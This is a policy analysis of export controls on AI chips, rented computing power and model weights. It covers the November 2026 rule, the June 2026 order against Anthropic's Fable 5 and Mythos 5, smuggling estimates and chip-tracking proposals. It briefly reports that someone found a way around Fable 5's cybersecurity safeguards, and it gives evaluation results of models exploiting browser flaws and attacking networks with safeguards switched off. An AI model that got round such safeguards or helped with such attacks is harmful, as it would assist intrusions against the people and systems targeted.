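The word "for" makes the rule much broader. Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a start-up in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a bank in Shanghai. The bank neither owns nor rents any chips, but as Holland & Knight explain, the licence requirement still applies if the exporter has reason to know about the arrangement.

The exporter must obtain information from the data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use. An exporter that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that renting out too much computing power later would require one.

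The last duty matters because chips stay in use for years. If a data centre in Norway has only European customers when its chips arrive but takes on a large Chinese customer in 2028, its operator will need a licence even though the hardware has not moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The control also applies to American-owned data centres.

Data centres that have already supplied too much computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

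That gap is part of a larger doubt about BIS's legal authority over cloud services. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer power over these services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. BIS issued the November rule without that clearer power, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

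BIS also says that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 its regulations have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now reads this phrase as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and advises companies to report their own past violations. National Law Review expects many companies in the region to be surprised, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deals contestable. An operator in an allied country may thus learn that BIS regards a contract it considered lawful in 2024 as a violation.

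### Five countries and the Emirates

The November rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. The commerce secretary can add countries to this list. BIS decides case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and how closely its enforcement agencies coordinate with BIS. These criteria give the five governments something specific to improve, which the Diffusion Rule's published groups did not.

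Because American-owned recipients are exempt, a Japanese cloud company that wants to build a data centre in Malaysia must wait for a licence, while an American competitor there need not. The stated purpose of the licence requirement is to prevent diversion, but the exemption favours American companies more than that purpose justifies. Although BIS may find an American parent easier to punish, a Japanese parent is subject to a government that cooperates with Washington.

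The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. Exporters need a licence there too, according to Holland & Knight, unless the transaction involves only entities approved in advance. *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, a BIS page, records that the agency announced an easing of controls for the Emirates on 10 July. Emirati buyers' access depends on Washington's approval, not on any test shared with other suppliers.

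### Do allies control rented computing power?

The EU's dual-use regulation covers goods that leave the EU, electronic transmission of software and technology, and related services such as brokering and technical assistance. When a French data centre rents chips to a Chinese company, the chips stay in France, so the EU's control-list entry for chips does not by itself require a licence. The company would need one to buy the chips and ship them to China.

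Export control laws in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also centre on transfers of goods, software and technology. If one of these governments listed a chip, customers could probably still rent access to it without a licence unless the government wrote a separate rule for rentals, as the United States did after advising for 17 years that no rule covered them. Officials might use a catch-all control if they knew of a military purpose, but it would not apply to an ordinary commercial rental.

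American law fills the gap for now because it covers the chips wherever they are. The French operator could need a licence from Washington for a contract that no French official has to see. If BIS approved the contract and France objected, France would need another law to stop it. If BIS refused, Washington might ask France to help enforce a control that its parliament had never considered.

An ally that wanted to match the American rule would also have to decide whose policy within the US government to match. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. An ally could quickly copy the limit of 12 million TPP into its law, but the case-by-case decisions would be harder to copy because BIS has published no record of which customers it will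 accept above the limit.

### Pax Silica

The United States has a diplomatic forum where it could discuss licensing decisions. On 12 December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also signed at the launch, and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. The signatories promised to cooperate on investment and supply security, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The EU took part in the launch as a guest but did not sign.

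The declaration is a political commitment. It contains no control list, no common presumption for or against a sale, and no duty to consult before approving an export that another signatory has refused. Joint investment in mines and factories may make the signatories less vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, and so more willing to refuse sales, but each signatory still decides for itself whether to refuse.

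Washington's own decisions since then show how loose the commitment is. It opened the way for H200 sales to China five weeks after the launch. In November 2026 it made Singapore, one of the first signatories, one of the five countries that now need licences because of diversion.

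## Can model weights be controlled like chips?

Chip controls limit who can train and run a frontier model. A government can also try to control the finished model, and the United States has done so in two ways. In January 2025 it put certain model weights on its control list. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models. Customers normally used these models over the internet, without receiving the weights.

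### A file compared with a chip

Kimi K3, a model announced by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each parameter takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes and would fit on a single hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 37 minutes, and the sender would still have the original. A smuggler has to obtain every additional chip, while one stolen copy of the weights can supply any number of users.

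Customs officers can open a crate of servers and check it against the licence, but model weights can be sent as an encrypted file that looks like any other internet traffic. Controls on weights therefore depend much more on the developer's security than on border checks.

The number of suppliers looks more favourable to control. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a few firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models. But while Washington has a reason to consult allies on chips, because the supply chain also runs through the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, few allies have frontier weights to withhold. A like-minded group controlling weights would include one dominant supplier, the United States, but not its main rival, China.

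Model weights are easier to control than chips while they stay on the developer's servers, and much harder to control once they leak. Most customers never need the weights, because they can send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. The developer can record what customers do, refuse some requests and close accounts. No chipmaker has that much control over a chip it has delivered.

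### Entry 4E091

BIS said in January 2025 that it wanted to control weights as well as chips because a model's basic design and code are often public or easy to reconstruct, whereas the weights come from an expensive training run. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even when weights went to a trusted company in an allied country.

Entry 4E091 covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if their training took "10^26 or more" operations (quoted in Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). About 32,500 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

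The threshold used training computation as a stand-in for ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that such rules would become less reliable, because developers were also improving results by letting models reason for longer when they answer. That extra computation happens after training, so it would not have counted towards the threshold.

The entry's compute threshold could also rise. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, shows that BIS exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it exceeded the original threshold. A strong open release, even by a Chinese company, could therefore exempt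 American closed models from control. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when a rival can download an equally capable one.

For models that stayed above the floor, BIS required a licence to send the weights anywhere in the world. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of its 18 named partners could use an exception if they kept the weights in a secure facility outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would review other companies' licence applications with a presumption of denial.

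Security conditions included limits on how fast data could leave any system with access to the weights. Companies had to specially protect any connection fast enough to carry the weights out within six months. For a 2.8-terabyte model, that threshold is about 180 kilobytes per second, slower than most home internet connections.

The entry had its own foreign direct product rule, which in effect treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that weights a company produced abroad could fall under American law if the company used advanced chips made with American technology. If a French company had trained a model above the threshold on H100s in Norway, it would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Swiss bank, and BIS would have applied a presumption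 of denial. But the company could have published the same weights openly without a licence.

The exemption for published weights favoured the least controlled way of sharing a model. BIS had practical reasons for it, because nobody can recall a published file and closed models had generally been more capable than open ones. The rule also did not restrict API access. BIS would have restricted that access at approved foreign data centres only if it placed equivalent limits on computing inside the United States.

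BIS never enforced the entry, but it was still law in June 2026. In May, Congress's auditors at GAO confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the whole rule would remain legally in effect until the department formally rescinded it. BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026, removing both the entry and the foreign direct product rule for weights.

### The order to Anthropic

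Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards meant to block certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was offered to a smaller group of customers.

In June 2026 US officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher through Amazon's chief executive. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties.

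The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The order went far beyond that concern, since it applied equally to a hospital in London.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as an "is-informed" letter. Such letters work like the official-notice trigger in a catch-all control. They are quick because the government does not have to change the control list, publish general criteria or consult allies first.

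The order covered a German engineer at Anthropic's California office as well as a customer in Munich. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Many people also used the models indirectly, through other companies' software. Late on 12 June Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

Anthropic called the order disproportionate and the weakness narrow, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had a commercial interest in saying so, and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier. But researchers have found ways around the safeguards of many released models, so a rule that withdrew every such model would stop most releases. A narrower rule could depend on how much harm the bypass makes possible and whether other available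 models already allow it.

On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners included major American firms and government agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

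### What was the export?

When a customer abroad uses an American model, the weights typically stay on a server in the United States. Reddie argues that the customer can use a capability without possessing the technology, and that it is unclear whether existing export law covers this. BIS's old advice on rented computing power suggests the law does not.

The government's best argument, based on the deemed export rule, is that letting a foreign national use a model is like showing them controlled technology. But somebody who asks Mythos 5 to find a software flaw learns about the flaw and never sees the weights. An answer containing the design of a listed item might itself count as an export of technology, though that would justify controlling the answer, not every use of the model.

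Mondaq (2026) warns that if access does count as an export, companies could have to check not only the people who log in to a controlled model directly, but also internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sends it requests. An American company whose staff in 20 countries use a sales program might need to find out which model answers each request and who sent it.

Lifting the order did not settle this question. Removing entry 4E091 did not settle it either, because the June order did not depend on that entry.

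### The effect on allies

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, had no contractual remedy. Allied governments had no say in the decision and at first had no exemption from it. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

Allies have more influence over a control on goods, because they can refuse to copy it into their own law or to help enforce it. They could not keep Fable 5 running by refusing to cooperate, because its American developer had to obey an American order. To be independent of such decisions, an ally would need its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run them.

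Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They concede that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so losing access is more a growing danger than an immediate one. They compare this access to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. A frontier model is harder to duplicate because it needs replacing so often, but the incentive to build one's own is similar.

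They also report that, under an executive order of June 2026, the US government now has a permanent procedure for examining frontier models before developers release them. Reviewing a model before customers depend on it would be less disruptive than withdrawing it later, but the decision would still rest with the US government.

### Wassenaar's rules on hacking tools

Wassenaar has already tried to control dangerous software. In December 2013 its members added entries to their control list aimed at commercial spyware, after reports that European companies had sold it to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The entries covered systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion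 software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology for intrusion software. Suppose a researcher in Canada finds a flaw in a phone and writes a program to prove that an attacker could exploit it. Explaining that program to the manufacturer in California could count as exporting the controlled technology, so she might need a licence to warn the company. Licensing could also delay teams responding to an attack across several countries. When BIS proposed an American version of the control in May 2015, it drew so much criticism that the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

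In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also excluded software that only provides updates, and narrowed the wording on operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States put the revised entries into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The EU had applied the first version since the end of 2014.

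Frontier models would make this problem harder. The 2017 wording works because a bug report differs from a spyware control server. A general-purpose model may help write the bug report, the fix and the attack, and the June order cut off all three uses. The existing entries probably would not cover such a model, because they concern products specially designed for intrusion.

### Encryption and published material

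The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the early 1990s and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software. In 1995 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann published the source code of his encryption program PGP as a printed book, which people abroad could scan and turn back into software. The United States had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000.

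The old rules still caused some harm even then. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some websites into using the weak "export-grade" encryption that companies had built to comply with those rules. Wassenaar also still has encryption products on its control list, with broad exemptions for those sold on the mass market.

A skilled programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, but reproducing a frontier model also takes an enormous amount of computing power. Controls on model weights can therefore delay others for as long as the developer keeps the file secret, but they protect little once somebody publishes it.

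Wassenaar accepts this limit for software in general. Its lists exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Members would still need to decide how this exemption applies to open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, but some have licences that limit redistribution or use.

### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it showed a large gap on the hardest task and a smaller one on an attack against a simulated company network.

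| **Test** | **Kimi K3** | **Leading closed models** |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a broader measure of the browser test, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

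These results measure a gap in ability, but an earlier British report allows a rough estimate of the lag in time. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre said the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company but could not finish it. Four months later, Kimi K3 got just past halfway through a simulated attack on average and finished once. If the two simulations are comparable, the lag on this kind of task is a matter of months. It could be longer on the browser flaws, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result.

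The table may also overstate the advantage of closed models for a real attacker. The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone whom a closed model refuses may already find the weaker open model more useful.

Chip controls would do little to prevent such use. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips have less than 5 per cent of the computing power that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule requires a licence. A small group would not need a large cluster, although serving many customers would take more chips.

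A group of like-minded states could keep its members' best closed weights away from other countries, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing its own weights. The benefit would be a period when only members had the most capable models, and each strong open release would shorten it. This period could still give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same abilities, but those abilities would not stay scarce for as long as export controls can keep centrifuge parts scarce.

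Chinese developers may not always publish their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The United States and China would then both have a reason to withhold the same capabilities, much as a shared interest kept the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

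### Does anyone list weights today?

As of early December 2026, none of the four regimes and no American ally appears to have an entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. The United States has deleted its own entry. The EU's 2026 additions covered chips and chipmaking equipment, among other goods. Existing controls on weapons software or technology might cover a narrow model built for a listed purpose, but a general-purpose model does not fit them easily.

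An ally could add model weights to its control list without defining a new kind of export. The EU's dual-use regulation already covers electronic transmission of software and technology, so a company in Paris could need a licence to send listed weights to Shanghai. If the company kept the weights in Paris and sold only the model's answers, the EU would face the same gap as with rented chips and would probably need a separate rule.

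## How could members know where chips and computing power end up?

A licence for AI chips names a buyer and a destination, but after delivery the buyer can resell the chips or rent them to someone the licensing officer never considered. The older regimes mostly rely on buyers' promises, except where the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires IAEA inspections. Whether promises are enough for AI chips depends on how easily buyers can divert chips unnoticed and how much it matters if some chips are diverted.

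### A centrifuge plant, a chemical and a rack of chips

| | **Centrifuge plant** | **Dipropylamine** | **Rack of AI chips** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | A large building with thousands of machines | Drums or tanks | A tall cabinet |
| **Numbers shipped** | Very few plants | Bulk industrial trade | Hundreds of thousands of chips a quarter from one supplier |
| **Resale market** | Small and secret | Ordinary chemical traders | Open sale inside China |
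| **Signs of misuse** | Traces of enriched uranium | Missing quantities | Heavy electricity use, whatever the chips are doing |

Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

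Misuse is also harder to detect in a data centre than in a nuclear plant, where inspectors can take samples and test for undeclared enrichment. Ansari notes that electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large hidden data centre, but power use alone does not show whether it is training AI or modelling the climate. A cluster of 760 H100s draws only about a megawatt, as many factories do.

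In other ways chips are easier to track. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so a register could record nearly every chip at its source. Unlike a drum of chemicals, a chip can also respond to queries over a network. Small losses matter less too, because a few dozen missing chips cannot train a frontier model, while a few kilograms of nerve agent can kill many people. Verification matters more for chips than for most goods on the older lists, but it can tolerate more errors.

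### How many chips reached China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled into China. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate blends the two.

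The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess of 25 per cent draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. For every 100,000 smuggled chips detected, the true total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, but only 125,000 at 80 per cent.

Two alleged schemes also make up about nine-tenths of the 282,000. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could count only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is suspicious but does not prove that the missing chips went to China.

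Other estimates are similar. CNAS put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the gap of about $3 billion would amount to roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because countries sometimes record the same trade differently.

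Public records of individual shipments show far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Such records help investigators find routes but are a poor basis for estimating the total amount of diversion.

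### Three criminal cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. That August, the defendants allegedly showed Super Micro's auditors non-working replicas of the servers. They allegedly used some of the same replicas later for a Commerce Department inspection.

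One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not charged the company itself.

The second case is much smaller. According to Epoch AI, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

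The third example shows a partner government acting on its own territory. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents for server exports to China. They reportedly included a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)).

Prosecution usually comes too late to recover the advantage, because the chips are several generations old by the time a case closes. BIS generally takes four or five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026).

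### Certificates and visits

The cheapest check is an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and where. Governments have relied on these certificates for decades. Buyers can lie on them, although a false certificate can help prosecutors later. The Super Micro indictment describes false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

Officials can test the buyer's claim by visiting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled good, not just chips.

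Export control officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the visits. There were 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). If there were 12 all year, each would have made about 135 visits, more than two a week. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, its head told Congress (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for the whole enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million.

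More officers would not fix every weakness in the checks. The inspector general examined 676 checks from 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not verify the other 94. Staff picked the shipments largely by hand from millions of records. One staff member looked at transactions from the past year, another went back five years, and most did not indicate that they used the official targeting guide. The 80 per cent favourable rate is therefore weak evidence about buyers in general.

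Inspectors can test a random sample of servers instead of examining every one. If a tenth of the servers in a large data centre are missing or fake, an inspector who tests 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the inspector must choose the sample, arrive at short notice and confirm that the chips work, since counting boxes in a warehouse would not have been enough in the Super Micro case.

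### Checks on customers

Visits and certificates cover the hardware. To learn who rents it, governments depend on data centres to identify their customers, as the November 2026 rule effectively requires. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government cannot know how Chinese users use computing power or get around existing policy.

Much of the information already exists. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Software can also recognize AI training from patterns in power and network use. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide what they are doing.

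Customer checks should add only a modest cost for a single company, since banks already perform similar identity checks. Ansari rates them as feasible in the near term. Coordination is harder, because each provider sees only the computing power that a customer rents from it. If one customer rented from ten providers, those providers would have to share records with their competitors to notice.

### Timing a reply

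A trusted server can check that a chip is within a certain distance by timing its reply to a message. Only that chip can produce the correct reply, because the reply depends on a secret key stored inside it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond of the message being sent, the signal has travelled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip must be within about 150 km of the server.

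Real networks give a looser bound. Signals in glass fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip and the network equipment need time to respond. If a chip is 100 km from the server and connected by 150 km of cable, the round trip takes 1.5 milliseconds, and processing might add another 0.5. The server then measures 2 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 300 km. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

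A loose bound on a chip's distance from a server is often good enough. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so if a chip replied to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds, that would rule out Hainan and mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a one-millisecond reply to a server there would leave some doubt. Servers in other directions can narrow down the chip's location.

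Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. That is under 1 per cent of BIS's annual enforcement budget. He considers the software version a near-term option, because chips such as the H100 already have suitable security hardware.

The method shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A chip in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it. Regulators would also need a rule for chips that stop responding, since these may have been smuggled, broken or switched off.

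### The bill and Nvidia's plan

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), includes periodic on-site audits, so the department could choose audits instead of signal timing. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits.

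The committee's wording covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would apparently need no such mechanism unless they changed hands or moved.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

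The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology. This should be the first large test of tracking chips this way. Nvidia has an interest in showing that Congress need not go further, so results that outsiders can check would be more useful than its own assurances.

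The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to attach it and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers still had to pass the package.

### Features inside the chip

Future chips could also have a built-in meter that counts the operations they perform, so that an inspector could check whether a chip's owner had trained a model above an agreed size. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 chip's area, but Ansari found no working prototype.

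The H100 has a protected mode in which it can already produce a signed report about its own software. At the time of Ansari's review, this mode did not work across many chips at once, while frontier training uses thousands. He argues that, as with nuclear inspections, it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find, even if the hardware could not prevent it.

Another proposal would make a chip slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed unless somebody regularly renewed its digital licence. This would discourage smuggling, because a smuggled chip would soon be nearly useless. It would also let whoever controls the licences shut down an ally's data centres. After the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, few allies would consider this unlikely. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown could reduce the danger, but nobody has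 designed such a system in detail.

### Who would do the checking?

National agencies have legal powers and access to intelligence, but they need permission to work abroad. Each member could instead inspect the data centres on its own territory and share the results. But if Malaysia joined, Japan would have to trust Malaysian inspectors to be thorough with data centres that their government had worked to attract.

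Chipmakers and server companies already know their customers and can check more sites than 25 officials can, but they also profit from the sales. In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance team carried out an audit, and one of the people accused of deceiving that team sat on the company's board.

A common body would depend less on any one government or company. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register of chips and separates setting rules from enforcing them and verifying compliance. The proposal is meant to make a worldwide pause in AI training possible, which goes well beyond export control, but a smaller group could divide the work in the same way.

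Members would have good reasons to resist such a body. Data centres hold model weights and customers' data, and some are used for military work. A complete register would also reveal how much computing power each country has and where it is. Equal inspection would place the largest burden on the United States, which hosts more AI chips than any other country and has so far done most of the inspecting.

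Location checks are less intrusive than site visits, because a server could report only whether a chip is in an approved country. But someone has to run the servers and hold the records that link each key to a chip. If Nvidia or the US government does this, allies would be relying on the Americans for information about hardware in their own data centres.

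## What would a plurilateral regime for frontier AI contain?

Since 2022, former officials and researchers have proposed several new groups that could control AI chips or the machines that make them. The smallest would have six members, and the largest would be global. Most of the proposals describe the group's members and aims in more detail than how it would settle disagreements over a sale, which CoCom and Wassenaar had trouble doing.

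### From a fifth regime to a global one

In May 2022, a former US Commerce Department official and a Georgetown University researcher proposed a fifth regime, made up of "techno-democracies", to sit alongside the existing four (Wolf and Weinstein 2022). The coalition against Russia had just shown that allies could change their laws to control items outside the regimes' lists. The new group would pursue older aims that Russia can obstruct, and newer ones such as countering China's drive to dominate key technologies. Wassenaar cannot take on the newer aims, because under its founding document it "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

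To join, a government would need the legal power to control unlisted items and target specific countries, and it would need to hire more technical experts. In return, members would face fewer licence requirements when trading with each other, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports. As a modest first new control, members would align their existing rules on sales to military users in arms-embargoed countries.

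The US commerce secretary and the head of BIS supported the idea of a new regime and said they were working on it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says* (2022). The following February, Wolf (2023) was still urging senators to back the effort. The allies have since relied on matching national control lists instead.

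Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, have proposed regimes that cover more than export controls. In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, Benson and Mouradian propose adding investment screening, supply chains and industrial strategy. In *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich propose a regime with three pillars: rules of governance, help for members that lack capacity, and controls. A wider agenda gives members more room to exchange concessions, since a country that gives up chip sales could gain investment, but it also adds issues on which they may disagree.

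Other proposals are narrower. Tobin, a former National Security Council official, argued for small groups, each formed around one technology (Export Compliance Daily, *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says*, 2022). In 2026, Just Security proposed such a group for chipmaking equipment, a "CoCom 2.0" that would start with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, and later extend to the rest of the chip supply chain. Ford had suggested the same members for chip controls in 2022, but with Britain in place of Germany.

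Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the nuclear exports that states without IAEA safeguards can receive. An international AI agency would set safeguards for frontier training and check whether states comply. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state that the agency had not found compliant, but a state could regain access by meeting the standard.

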